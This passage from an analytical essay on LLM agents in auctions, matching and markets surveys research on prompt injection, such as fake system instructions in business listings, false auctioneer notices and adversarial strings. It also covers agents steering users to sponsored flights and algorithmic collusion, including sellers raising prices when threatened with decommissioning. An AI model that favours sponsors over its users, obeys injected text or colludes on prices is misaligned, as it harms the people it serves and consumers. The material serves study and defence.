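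The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to travellers who seemed well off than to those who seemed poor. The average rates were 64 and 49 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro's were 74 and 27 percent. Suppose the sponsored flight costs 400 dollars, the other costs 200, and a well-off traveller takes whichever one Gemini recommends. She pays 348 dollars on average if she is honest about her circumstances and 254 if she pretends to be poor.

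Agents can also favour a platform without being told to. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that shopping agents avoid products with a "Sponsored" label but strongly prefer those the platform marks as its overall pick. To sell a product to such agents, a platform would do better to endorse it than to advertise it. In *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a test of 17 open-weight models, the order of a platform's options mattered less than its requests for the user's data.

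It is harder to show that this leaves people worse off. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people. A chatbot that actively promoted randomly chosen e-books got many more people to select them than ordinary search results did. When people could then swap their book for a dollar, the two groups didn't differ significantly. An e-book is a small purchase, though, and people who overpay for a flight may never learn that a cheaper one was available.

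Measuring within-range regret would not expose the least loyal agents. A traveller can get a better recommendation from Gemini 3 Pro by lying, and a tester who varied her description would discover this. An agent that recommended the sponsored flight to everyone would have no within-range regret, because no description would get the traveller a better answer. To catch it, the tester would have to compare its recommendation with every flight on the list.

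## Prompt injection: when someone else chooses the report

A booking agent that recommends sponsored flights is at least following instructions from the company that runs it. Prompt injection, text written to look like an instruction, can give similar influence to anyone whose writing the agent reads, including a rival bidder or a seller.

Suppose Ana values a painting at 10, but her agent bids 4 in a second-price auction. The auctioneer sees the bid but not the reason for it. If Ana told the agent to bid 4 in the hope of a bargain, the bid is a strategic misreport. If the agent mistook the auction for a first-price one, the bid is an error. If a critic's review convinced the agent that the painting is a copy, the low bid comes from ordinary persuasion. If the agent obeyed a command in Ben's public profile to bid no more than 4, the low bid comes from prompt injection.

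The agent can weigh a review of the painting against other evidence about it. Ben's command contains no such evidence, so an agent that serves Ana has no reason to let the command affect her bid.

A false but relevant claim is harder to classify. Suppose a restaurant's description mentions an award it never won. A diner may well care about awards, and the claim could fool a person as easily as an agent. An agent that believes it and books a table has reasoned sensibly from a false premise, so this is closer to fraud than to injection. That distinction no longer holds when the lie is about the rules. If Ben poses as the auctioneer and announces that nobody may bid more than 4, he has made a false factual claim, but an agent that believes it will also obey it.

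### Why strategy-proofness doesn't help

The strategy-proofness inequality varies only Ben's own report. Suppose he can also write a text $t$ that Ana's agent reads before it bids. Ana's report is then a function $a(\theta_A, t)$ of her value and Ben's text, and Ben's payoff is

$$u_B\big(f(r_B,\, a(\theta_A, t),\, r_C),\, \theta_B\big).$$

For any text $t$, Ben's best report $r_B$ is still his true value. But strategy-proofness does not restrict how his payoff changes with $t$, so he may gain a great deal by choosing the text well. His best plan is to attack Ana's agent and then bid honestly. The second-price rule makes this easier, because he doesn't have to know how well the attack worked. In a first-price auction, he would have to guess Ana's new bid before choosing his own.

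The table shows what different attacks do when Ana, Ben and Chloe value the painting at 10, 8 and 5.

| Attack | Winner | Price | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Winner's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ana | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Ben makes Ana's agent bid 4 | Ben | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Seller makes Ben's agent bid 9.99 | Ana | 9.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 10 |
| Seller makes Ben's agent bid 12 | Ben | 10 | 0 | −2 | 8 |
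| Seller's listing doubles every bid | Ana | 16 | −6 | 0 | 10 |

When Ben attacks, he gains 3, Ana loses the 2 she would have gained, and the seller's revenue falls from 8 to 5. The painting also goes to Ben, who values it at 8, instead of Ana, who values it at 10. The attack doesn't need to be precise, since any bid below 8 from Ana's agent lets Ben win, and any bid below 5 gives him the lowest possible price.

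The seller wants to raise bids, especially the losing bid that sets the price. She would need to know Ana's value to push Ben's bid to just below it, but she loses no money by overshooting. If Ben's agent bids 12, he wins and pays Ana's bid of 10. The seller can also easily reach every bidder's agent, because they all read her listing.

A hard limit on each agent's bid, equal to the value its principal stated, would stop all three of the seller's attacks but not Ben's, because a bid of 4 is within Ana's limit.

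### A school place and a vote

The same thing can happen in markets without prices. Suppose Ana and Ben are applying to schools X and Y, which have one place each. Both prefer X, which gives Ana priority. Under deferred acceptance, Ana gets X and Ben gets Y. No ranking Ben could submit would get him X. But if he writes something that makes Ana's agent rank Y first, he gets X and she gets Y.

The school system would find nothing wrong with this result, because the matching is stable for the rankings it received. Only someone who knew Ana's true ranking could see that she and X would both rather have each other.

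Suppose five people vote between A and B, and three of them prefer A. With two candidates, majority voting is strategy-proof, since voting for the candidate you like less can never help the one you prefer. If everyone votes honestly, A wins 3 to 2. An attacker who changes one ballot from A to B reverses the result.

A larger margin may offer little extra protection if many of the voters' agents run on the same model and read the same web page. In a vote of 60 to 40, an attacker would have to change 11 ballots to reverse the result. But a text that works on one agent will probably work on others like it, so a single text might change all 11.

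### Bribery without payment

Long before language models, theorists studied changes to other people's reports, usually by assuming that someone pays for them. In *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*, Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra study how hard it is for an outsider to determine whether bribing a certain number of voters can make a chosen candidate win. The difficulty depends heavily on the details of the election. In some settings the problem is NP-complete, even though a voter could quickly compute her own best false ballot.

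An outsider who can alter agents' ballots by prompt injection faces much the same computation as one who bribes voters. The hardness results for bribery therefore apply too, but like those for strategic voting, they don't protect a committee of five. A briber is limited by a budget, but an injected agent doesn't need to be paid, so the number of ballots an attacker can change depends on how many agents read the injected text and obey it.

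Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, calls a rule bribe-proof if it is strategy-proof and no participant can pay another to misreport so that both end up better off. The second-price auction is not bribe-proof. If Ana bids 4, Ben gains 3 and Ana loses 2, so a payment of 2.50 from Ben to Ana leaves each of them 0.50 better off. With an injection, Ben gets the same misreport from Ana's agent without paying and keeps the whole 3.

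Schummer proves that if there are finitely many outcomes and any type can turn into any other through gradual changes, then under a bribe-proof rule one participant's report can't affect another's payoff. If the possible preferences are also varied enough, the rule must always choose the same outcome, whatever anyone reports. *Bribing and Signalling in Second Price* similarly finds that in auctions with private values, no efficient and strategy-proof mechanism resists even very simple collusion between bidders.

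These results assume that the two participants trust each other, and that the briber gains enough to compensate the other. An attacker needs neither trust nor a large gain, so some rules that resist bribery don't resist injection. Suppose the three colleagues who want the office at 18, 20 and 25 degrees would each pay $1 per degree to bring the temperature closer to their ideal. The median rule picks 20. If the second colleague claimed to want 25, the rule would pick 25. The third would gain $5, but the second would lose $5, so no bribe could benefit both. In Schummer's model, the median rule is bribe-proof for preferences like these. But if the third colleague could use prompt injection to make the second one's agent report 25, he would gain the $5 without paying a bribe.

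To remove every motive for injection, a rule would have to ensure that nobody could ever gain by changing another participant's report. If Ana's true value is 10, Ben must do no better when her report becomes 4, and if her true value is 4, he must do no better when it becomes 10. So his payoff must be the same in both cases, and by the same reasoning, no participant's payoff could depend on anyone else's report. A second-price auction doesn't meet this condition. Ben gets nothing when Ana bids 10 and gains 3 when she bids 4, as he should if the painting is to go to whoever values it most. A useful mechanism will therefore almost always give someone a reason to tamper with other people's agents, so protection against injection has to come from outside the mechanism.

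### Designing for faulty participants

Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, asks whether a mechanism can produce the right outcome even if some participants behave unpredictably. Up to $k$ of the $n$ participants may be faulty, meaning that they may do anything, and nobody knows who they are. Eliaz had mistaken and malicious people in mind, but a prompt-injected agent also fits the definition.

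The first requirement is that everyone else's planned action remains their best choice whatever the faulty participants do. Honest bidding in a second-price auction meets this requirement for any number of faulty bidders, because it is a dominant strategy. The second requirement is that the outcome is still right, which the auction does not guarantee. Eliaz points out that a single faulty bidder who bids above the highest true value gets the item. Ana's injected agent instead bids too little, so the painting goes to the wrong person even though honest bidding is still best for Ben and Chloe.

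Eliaz proves that designers can do better when at most $k$ of the $n$ participants are faulty and $k < n/2 - 1$. Two further conditions must hold, one being that an outcome is acceptable whenever all but one participant like it best. Tolerating one faulty participant therefore requires at least five participants, and tolerating two requires at least seven.

The mechanism in the proof relies on redundancy. Each participant reports everyone's preferences, including their own, and proposes an outcome. If at least $n - k$ participants submit the same preferences and an outcome that suits those preferences, the others can't change that outcome.

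This solution won't work for Ana's auction, because it assumes the participants know one another's preferences. If Ana's agent reports 4, nobody else can correct it. Redundancy might help in a group where people know each other well, or if Ana gives her value to several agents that read different sources. But the guarantee fails once more than $k$ participants are faulty, and one text in a seller's listing could reach every agent.

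### Hidden instructions in business descriptions

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested how easily agents follow such texts in a simulated market they built. Customers' agents looked for a restaurant or a contractor, exchanged messages with businesses' agents, and paid for an order. Each customer's agent was told to find a business that met all the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

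The researchers then let a business manipulate its description in five ways and compared the results with those of an honest description. Three of the methods would be familiar from advertising to people: invented awards and certificates, invented reviews and popularity figures, and attempts to frighten customers away from competitors. The other two were prompt injections. The basic one imitated a system instruction to choose this business, and the strong one imitated an emergency warning against all the others.

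None of the five methods had much effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of them, although the strong injection had some success with Gemini in the restaurant market. Injections often diverted all payments from GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to the manipulating business. Invented awards and reviews also won extra payments, especially from the two small models. A seventh model, Qwen3-14B, completed too few purchases for its results to show much about manipulation.

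The strong injection combined a command with false claims about the competitors' safety. A good agent would have acted on those claims if they had been true, so the experiment can't show whether Gemini was responding to the command or to the claims.

The models that resisted manipulative text all still strongly favoured the first offer they received, choosing it between 60 and 100 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o always accepted the first offer in some conditions. A restaurant that wanted Sonnet's business would therefore have gained a great deal by answering faster than its competitors, although inventing an award would not have helped it.

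These markets had no rule that made honesty optimal, so the experiment measures how easily agents are influenced rather than how a strategy-proof mechanism would perform. But a model that gives all its customers' money to a business because of a sentence in the business's description is very unlikely to be safe in an auction where rivals can send it messages. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist more of these texts.

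### Influence without instructions

An attacker may not need to give an agent any instructions. Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, studied language models that set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. One firm could change how market information appeared to a rival's agent by reformatting the prices, reordering the firms, or adding a sentence of commentary, such as a remark that demand was weakening. Demand in the simulation never changed, so the commentary was irrelevant.

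Lee and Park measured the effect with an index of the firms' average profit in the last 50 rounds:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^{NE}}{\pi^{M} - \pi^{NE}}$$

Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the actual average profit, $\pi^{NE}$ is the profit in competitive equilibrium, and $\pi^{M}$ is the profit if the firms jointly set the most profitable prices. The index is 0 under competition and 1 under full cooperation. With the demand formula and costs in the experiment, an index of about −1.95 means the firms make no profit on average, and a lower index means they lose money by selling below cost.

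The table shows the index for markets with two firms, with and without the remark about weak demand. It also shows two defences. One deletes the commentary before the agent reads it. The other tells the agent to keep its price within certain limits, including a minimum equal to its cost, and uses software to enforce those limits.

| Model | No attack | Attack | Attack, commentary deleted | Attack, price limits |
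|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | −1.88 | 0.08 | −1.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | −1.95 | 0.61 | −1.52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.72 | −0.41 | 0.59 | −1.09 |
| Gemma-2 9B | −0.15 | −3.84 | 0.36 | −1.89 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −1.19 | −3.95 | −0.21 | −1.70 |
| Mistral 7B | −1.08 | −3.78 | −1.45 | −1.74 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −1.75 | −2.47 | −1.41 | −1.85 |

One gloomy sentence brought profits in GPT-4o's market close to zero. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen family, the effect rose from 0.72 for the 7B model to 1.39 for the 14B, then fell to 0.35 for the 72B. Neutral sentences in the same place had much smaller effects, so the content of the commentary mattered, not just the extra text.

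Some of the smaller effects are less reliable. For example, changing the number format raised Llama's index by 1.28 on average, but Llama's index without any attack differed by more than that between the main experiment (−1.19) and a second set of runs (0.79). The remark about weak demand lowered profits sharply in both sets of runs.

It is also unclear why a firm would carry out this attack. Its own agent responded to the rival's lower prices by cutting prices too. In markets with two firms, the attacker's price fell by 83 to 99 percent as much as the target's, so the attacker probably lost nearly as much profit as its victim. Customers benefited from the lower prices. Unlike Ben, who gains 3 from his attack on Ana, a firm would need some further aim, such as driving its rival out of business.

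Deleting the commentary worked better than limiting prices in every case. The limits stopped the target from selling below cost but often left it charging barely above cost, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with them than with no defence. But in a real market, a remark about weak demand might be true, and an agent that never saw such remarks would miss real changes in demand. A bidder in a second-price auction who knows what the item is worth to her could safely ignore such remarks.

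### An attacker that learns from its profits

Tests with a fixed set of manipulative texts may underestimate the danger, since a real opponent can keep trying until something works. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) therefore improved their attacker, GPT-5.2, by repeatedly generating new versions of its instructions and keeping the ones that earned the most. The search ran for only five rounds and used no examples of known attacks, and no person or model judged whether a message was manipulative.

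Of the four games, the closest to Ana's auction is a first-price auction in which two bidders each value the item at 30 and can talk before submitting sealed bids. In another game, two players bargain over how to divide 100. Each has a cost of 30, so a deal creates a joint gain of 40, and without a deal both get zero. The table shows the average results for six target models.

| Target | Auction: attacker's gain before learning | Auction: attacker's gain after learning | Bargaining: target's result under attack | Bargaining: target's result with added rules |
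|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.2 | 29.2 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5 | 20.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 6.8 | 24.1 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 9.2 | 27.6 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 4.5 | 27.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 16.8 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

The attacker could gain at most 30 in the auction, by winning with a bid of zero. Against GPT-OSS-120B, it gained 29.2, so it won almost every time at a price close to zero. In the bargaining game, all six models lost money on average, although they could have avoided any loss by refusing. GPT-5.2 lost an average of 13.1 to a copy of itself.

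Some of the successful messages were prompt injections, but the attacker relied more on ordinary bargaining tactics, such as false deadlines and invented limits. In the auction, it sometimes suggested that both bidders keep their bids low, then bid more than it had implied it would. At other times it posed as an official, announced that only very small bids were valid, and threatened penalties for larger ones. A filter that looks for commands might catch the false official, but it would probably miss a friendly suggestion to keep bids low.

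The first-price rule gave the agents a reason to listen to each other. Under the second-price rule, Ana's agent could ignore everything Ben says about his plans. A false notice about which bids are valid could still work, because every bidder has to follow the real rules. Wang and colleagues did not test a strategy-proof auction, so we don't know how much of the attacker's gain would remain under one.

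They tested a simple defence by selecting the most damaging conversations, asking the target model to write a short list of lessons from them, and adding the list to its instructions. In the bargaining game, all six models then made a profit on average. In the auction, the attacker no longer gained 25 or more in any episode.

The defended models still earned less than half of the 20 that an equal split would have given them. They also faced the same attackers whose tricks they had just studied. In early tests with attackers that learned again, most defended models still did well, but some needed more rounds of lessons. Newer models may start out more resistant than GPT-5.2, but attackers can use newer models too.

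### One compromised agent in a group

In the 3–2 vote, the attacker changes one ballot and doesn't affect the other four voters. If the agents talk before they vote, a compromised agent may also change the others' votes. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, tested this with groups of agents that had to decide whether a request was harmful. The attacker knew only one member of the group and used that model's weights to compute a string of characters that made it call harmful requests safe and defend this answer in a debate.

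In groups of two, the attack succeeded if both agents agreed on the wrong answer. When the known agent was Qwen2, this happened in 97 percent of cases with Llama 3 as its partner but only 8 percent with Vicuna. Without an attack, each pair was wrong in at most 2.5 percent of cases. Larger groups discussed the question and then decided by majority vote. The attack became less successful as these groups grew, up to one compromised agent with 100 others. All the models were older and open-weight, and most were small. The method works directly only on a model whose weights the attacker has.

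A filter for improbable text stopped many of these strings because they looked like gibberish, but it mostly failed against a version of the attack that produced readable sentences. Asking each agent to check its own answer before the debate helped somewhat.

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, studied a different arrangement, in which one agent asks five others for their opinions and then decides alone. They secretly instructed between zero and five of the advisers to argue for a particular wrong answer. Most models coped well with one or two dishonest advisers, but their accuracy collapsed with three, a majority. With five, the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B fell below 10 percent. Dishonest advisers were also more persuasive when they ran on more capable models or wrote longer arguments.

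Following a majority is reasonable when the advisers are honest, independent and usually right. If three out of five such advisers agree, their agreement is good evidence. But it is a mistake to treat the three as independent when one attacker may control them all. An attacker who can create unlimited advisers can always obtain a majority.

Both experiments used questions with correct answers, where it makes sense to consult others. But when an agent votes on behalf of Ana, who prefers A, three other agents' arguments for B are not evidence that she prefers B. The agent could therefore treat her stated preference as final unless the discussion reveals facts she would want to know, such as B's real cost.

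### Settling the report before the agent reads anything

Strategy-proofness can't prevent an injection, but it makes it much easier to defend against one by ignoring rivals' messages. In a second-price auction, Ana's best bid depends only on her own value. Once she has stated that value, ordinary software can submit it, and no language model needs to read Ben's messages. The same is true of a ranking under deferred acceptance, or a vote between two candidates. In a first-price auction or under the Boston mechanism, an agent that ignored all information about its rivals would give up some of its principal's advantage.

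The defence is weaker if Ana doesn't yet know what the painting is worth to her. Her agent then has to read about the painting, and the seller will have written at least some of what it reads. The agent can still ignore Ben, and Ana can check the proposed value herself before the software submits it. A mechanism can also help by accepting only numbers or rankings and passing no free text between participants.

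Ana's check takes a few seconds, which users of fully autonomous agents are trying to save. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys new payment protocols that let agents buy services without a person approving each transaction. Several verify an agent's identity or its authority to spend. This verification would not catch the injected bid of 4, because the bid comes from Ana's agent and is well within her budget.

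## Collusion among agents

Bidders can lower the price by agreeing on what to bid, without tampering with each other's agents. Strategy-proofness gives the seller little protection against this, because it only ensures that no bidder gains by misreporting on its own. Agents may also keep prices favourable to themselves without an agreement, which economists call tacit collusion.

### Groups that misreport together

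A direct mechanism is group strategy-proof if no group of participants can make all its members strictly better off by misreporting together. In other words, there must be no group $S$, with true types $\theta_S$, that can find joint reports $r_S$ for which

$$u_i(f(r_S, r_{-S}), \theta_i) > u_i(f(\theta_S, r_{-S}), \theta_i) \quad \text{for all } i \in S,$$

whatever reports $r_{-S}$ the others send. A strong version also rules out joint misreports that help some members and hurt none.

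The second-price auction satisfies the weaker version. Only one member of a group can win the item, and the others gain at most zero, when they would have gained at least that by bidding honestly. But the auction fails the stronger version. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe value a painting at 10, 8 and 5. If Ben bids zero and the others bid honestly, Ana pays 5 instead of 8, and Ben loses nothing.

Dubins and Freedman proved that under deferred acceptance, no group of students can all get schools they prefer by misreporting together. But one student can sometimes help others without getting a worse school herself. In the earlier market, Ana, Ben and Chloe ended up at schools Y, X and Z. Chloe gets Z whether she ranks it first or last, but if she ranks it first, Ana and Ben get their first choices, X and Y.

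Even the weaker version protects little once participants can pay each other outside the mechanism, as Ana could pay Ben.

### A bidding ring in two auction formats

Suppose Ana and Ben form a ring against Chloe, agreeing that Ana will bid for the painting and Ben will not bid. For simplicity, assume that all three know one another's values, that bids are in whole cents, and that nobody bids more than the painting is worth to them.

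| | Price | Ana's gain before paying Ben | Most Ben can gain by defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, no ring | 8 | 2 | – |
| Second-price, ring | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| First-price, no ring | 8.01 | 1.99 | – |
| First-price, ring | 5.01 | 4.99 | 2.98 |

In the second-price auction, Ana bids her true value of 10 and pays Chloe's bid of 5. To win by breaking his promise, Ben would have to bid more than 10 and pay 10 for something worth 8 to him. He can't gain by defecting, so Ana doesn't need to trust him.

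In the first-price auction, Ana has to bid low to benefit from the ring. If she bids 5.01, Ben can bid 5.02 and gain 2.98. She could promise to pay him afterwards for staying silent, but he would want at least 2.98, which leaves her with at most 2.01. She would have gained 1.99 without the ring, so the ring earns her at most two cents more. She could also protect herself by bidding 8.01, but then she pays as much as she would without the ring.

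The strategy-proof format is easier to rig because the payment rule that makes it safe for Ana to bid her full value also lets her deter Ben for free.

### When low bids can last without an agreement

Bidders who meet repeatedly may keep prices low without making promises or payments to each other. Suppose Ana and Ben are the only bidders in an endless series of first-price auctions. Each values every item at 1, and a coin toss settles ties. Competition would push both bids up to almost 1 in a single auction, but in the series they might both bid almost zero and each win half the time.

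Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, meaning that a gain of 1 in the next auction is worth $\gamma$ now. If both keep bidding almost zero, each expects to gain 1/2 per auction, for a total of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

If Ana bids slightly more, she wins for certain and gains almost 1. But suppose Ben would respond by bidding almost 1 in every later auction, so that she gains nothing from then on. Low bidding can last if

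$$\frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)} \ge 1, \quad \text{that is, if } \gamma \ge \frac{1}{2}.$$

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, derive the exact minimum discount factors for sustaining collusion when bids must lie on a grid. With 19 possible bids from 0.05 to 0.95, both bidders can sustain bidding low every time only if the discount factor is at least 0.49 in a first-price auction or 0.51 in a second-price auction, so the format hardly matters for this form of collusion.

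The auction format matters a great deal if the bidders take turns winning instead of using payments, as Ana and Ben's ring did. In the first-price auction, the bidder whose turn it is to lose could win by raising her bid slightly, and she will wait for her turn only if the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least about 0.63. In the second-price auction, the winner bids 0.95 and pays 0.05, so the loser has almost nothing to gain by defecting, and a discount factor of 0.03 is enough.

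Software agents can easily meet these conditions. An advertiser's agent may bid in thousands of auctions a day, so a gain in the next auction is worth almost as much as a gain in this one. But the conditions only make lasting low bids possible. Two patient bidders may also compete in every auction, and the theory does not determine which outcome agents will reach.

### Learning algorithms in repeated auctions

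Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated this market with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each possible bid earns, usually picks the bid with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another. For each auction format, they ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each. The seller ended up earning 0.95 per item in second-price auctions, the most possible with the bids allowed, but only 0.24 in first-price auctions.

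The ring example would suggest the opposite. The algorithms kept no record of who had won the last auction, so they couldn't take turns or plan to punish a higher bid, and something else must have kept their bids low.

The researchers tested several explanations by changing the simulation. The algorithms also competed fully when the winner paid a mixture of the two bids that was close to the second-price rule. Such a mixture has no dominant strategy, so full competition did not depend on having one. When the algorithms started with a preference for bids of 0.4, bids rose to the competitive level in second-price auctions but stayed low in first-price ones.

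The best explanation is that the two auction formats give the winner different incentives after one algorithm outbids the other. In a first-price auction, the winner earns more by lowering its bid until it is just above its rival's, so the two bids tend to meet again at a low level. In a second-price auction, the winner has no reason to lower its bid. Adding an artificial pull towards lower bids made second-price bids fall below the competitive level too.

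The low bids that Q-learners make in first-price auctions may depend on both bidders using the same algorithm with the same settings. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2023), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced the low bids but found that they could disappear when the two Q-learners used different settings, and that they did disappear when a Q-learner faced another common type of learning algorithm. Collusion was the exception across the markets they simulated.

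They offer another explanation for the revenue losses that some advertising exchanges reported after switching to first-price auctions. Agents that bid on behalf of advertisers often maximise the return on each dollar spent rather than total profit. With few such bidders, a first-price auction earns the seller less than a second-price auction even when everybody bids competitively. A seller who saw only falling revenue could easily mistake this for collusion.

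### Collusion, mistakes and slow learning

Economists usually explain lasting collusion by the threat of punishment. In the repeated auction, Ana keeps her bid low because Ben would punish her for raising it. She might instead bid low because she misunderstands the rules or hasn't yet discovered that a higher bid earns more. The seller then loses the same amount, but Ana has no reason to keep bidding low once she learns better.

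Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, propose three tests to tell these cases apart. They trained learning algorithms, not language models, to sell electricity, and checked:

- whether rivals lower their prices after one seller starts competing, then gradually return to the old ones;
- whether prices fall when the sellers can't remember much and care little about the future;
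- whether a seller could profit at once by competing harder, but would earn less than before after the others responded.

Some markets had unusually high profits and showed other signs of collusion. Others had equally suspicious profits, but further tests didn't clearly support collusion.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found high profits without punishment. They had Q-learning algorithms trade an asset whose true value the algorithms knew. Large orders move the price against the trader, so traders earn more if they all hold back. The algorithms held back almost as much as a cartel would, but when the researchers forced one to trade more, it profited and its rival didn't react. The algorithms had abandoned large orders too early because random price movements made those orders look unprofitable.

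### Small changes to a prompt

Language models can reach high prices much faster than Q-learners, since they don't need a long training period in each market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw recent prices and its own firm's sales and profits, and could leave itself notes. It couldn't send messages, and its prompt contained an instruction to maximise long-run profit but no mention of collusion.

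The researchers compared two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs each. One told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other included the statement that a firm usually sells more when it charges less than its competitor. Prices rose above the competitive level with both, but they were much higher with the first, where total profits were close to what a monopolist would earn. The second version didn't give the agents any new information. GPT-4 agents with the first prompt were asked 20 times whether a firm usually sells more by undercutting its competitor, and they answered yes every time.

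Telling agents to prefer early profits to later ones should make collusion harder, because it lowers the discount factor. When the researchers added this instruction to the second prompt, the average price fell only from 1.69 to 1.68, and the agents mentioned price wars in their notes 1.7 times as often.

Like GPT-4, GPT-5.2 set prices above the competitive level. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Profits were 22 percent above the competitive level.

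They also ran repeated first-price auctions between two GPT-4 bidders with the same value $v$, with 12 runs for each of two prompts. One prompt included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments and higher profits when the bidder wins, and the other included a reminder that higher bids are more likely to win. Both statements are true of every first-price auction. Bidders earned an average of $0.115v$ each per auction with the first prompt, but only $0.006v$ with the second. Since the two bidders' profits and the seller's revenue add up to $v$, the seller received about 77 percent of the item's value in the first case and 99 percent in the second.

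A bidder's user could easily write either reminder without intending to collude. But the auction results don't establish that the bidders were colluding. GPT-4o, a later model in the same family, bids too low even in one-off second-price auctions, where there are no later rounds to consider. A reminder that low bids save money may have strengthened the same tendency. The researchers looked for evidence of punishment only in the pricing experiment.

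### Sellers that can talk to each other

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when agents can send messages. In a double auction, buyers submit bids and sellers submit asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid is at least as high as an asking price. The market had five buyers who valued each lot of metal at $100 and five sellers who valued it at $80. In each of 30 rounds, each trader could buy or sell one lot at the average of the matched bid and asking price.

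GPT-4.1 sellers could send one message per round to all the other sellers in ten sessions, but not in ten others. The prompt didn't suggest using the messages to collude. A second model rated how much each seller's written reasoning, excluding its messages, aimed at coordination. Sellers that could send messages scored higher, asked higher prices and gradually settled on similar ones.

The sellers with messages didn't earn more, though. The average trade price was 90.52 dollars with messages and 87.71 without, but total profit was 451 dollars with messages and 613 without. Both differences are uncertain because the 95 percent intervals overlap, and the interval for profit without messages runs from 385 to 919 dollars. Judging by the averages, sellers with messages completed only about 40 trades, compared with 80 for the others. They coordinated on asking prices that buyers often refused.

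Agrawal and colleagues treat 90 dollars as the competitive price because it is halfway between the two values. But with five buyers and five sellers, any price between 80 and 100 balances supply and demand, so an asking price above 90 could be ordinary hard bargaining. The coordination scores and the increasingly similar asking prices are better evidence of collusion than the price level.

Pressure from the seller's own company had a larger effect than messages did. When the prompt included a warning from the chief executive that agents with poor profit margins would be decommissioned, the average trade price rose to 96.26 dollars. On its own, a warning that a regulator was reading the messages lowered the average to 86.24 dollars. When sellers got both warnings, the average was 96.16 dollars, so adding the warning about the regulator made almost no difference.

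### Unlike agents and larger markets

Most of these experiments paired agents that were nearly identical. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, asked whether high prices survive when the agents differ. Their theory extends the condition for the repeated auction to sellers who set prices:

$$\bar{\delta} = \frac{\pi^{D} - \pi^{C}}{\pi^{D} - \pi^{*}}$$

Here $\bar{\delta}$ is the lowest discount factor at which collusion can last. $\pi^{D}$ is a seller's profit in the period when it undercuts its rival, $\pi^{C}$ is its profit when both collude, and $\pi^{*}$ is its profit when both compete. In the repeated auction these profits are 1, 1/2 and 0, which again gives a threshold of one half. Collusion cannot last if either seller's discount factor is below the threshold.

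The researchers tested this with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in almost the same market that Fish and colleagues used. They set an agent's patience by telling it how much to value future profits. The table shows average prices over ten runs, relative to the competitive price of $1.47 for two sellers.

| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 by |
|---|---|---|
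| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, one can't see its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, with 32 and 14 billion parameters | $1.78 | 21% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning algorithm | $1.51–1.58 | 2–8% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
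| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

Differences in patience, information and type of algorithm each lowered prices. A difference in model size didn't lower them, but the agents took more than twice as long to settle. The larger model kept its price fairly steady, and the smaller one learned to follow. Both models belong to the same family, so the result doesn't show how models from different developers would behave together.

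Adding sellers helped less than it appears from the table, because it also lowers the competitive price. Under the study's demand formula, that price falls to about $1.37 with three sellers, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. Five agents therefore still charged about 15 percent more than the competitive price for five sellers, although their prices never settled.

Collusion was also less fragile with a stronger model. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged 57 percent more than $1.47. A patient and a short-sighted agent charged 36 percent more than $1.47, and a pair with unequal access to prices charged 42 percent more. Differences between agents still lowered prices, but these mixed pairs charged more than two identical DeepSeek agents.

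Two short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents with a cost of $1 charged only $1.05. A seller who cared only about immediate profit would have charged $1.47, so the agents' low price was a mistake, though it benefited customers. Changing an agent's stated patience can apparently affect more than its discount factor.

### Does anyone punish a price cut?

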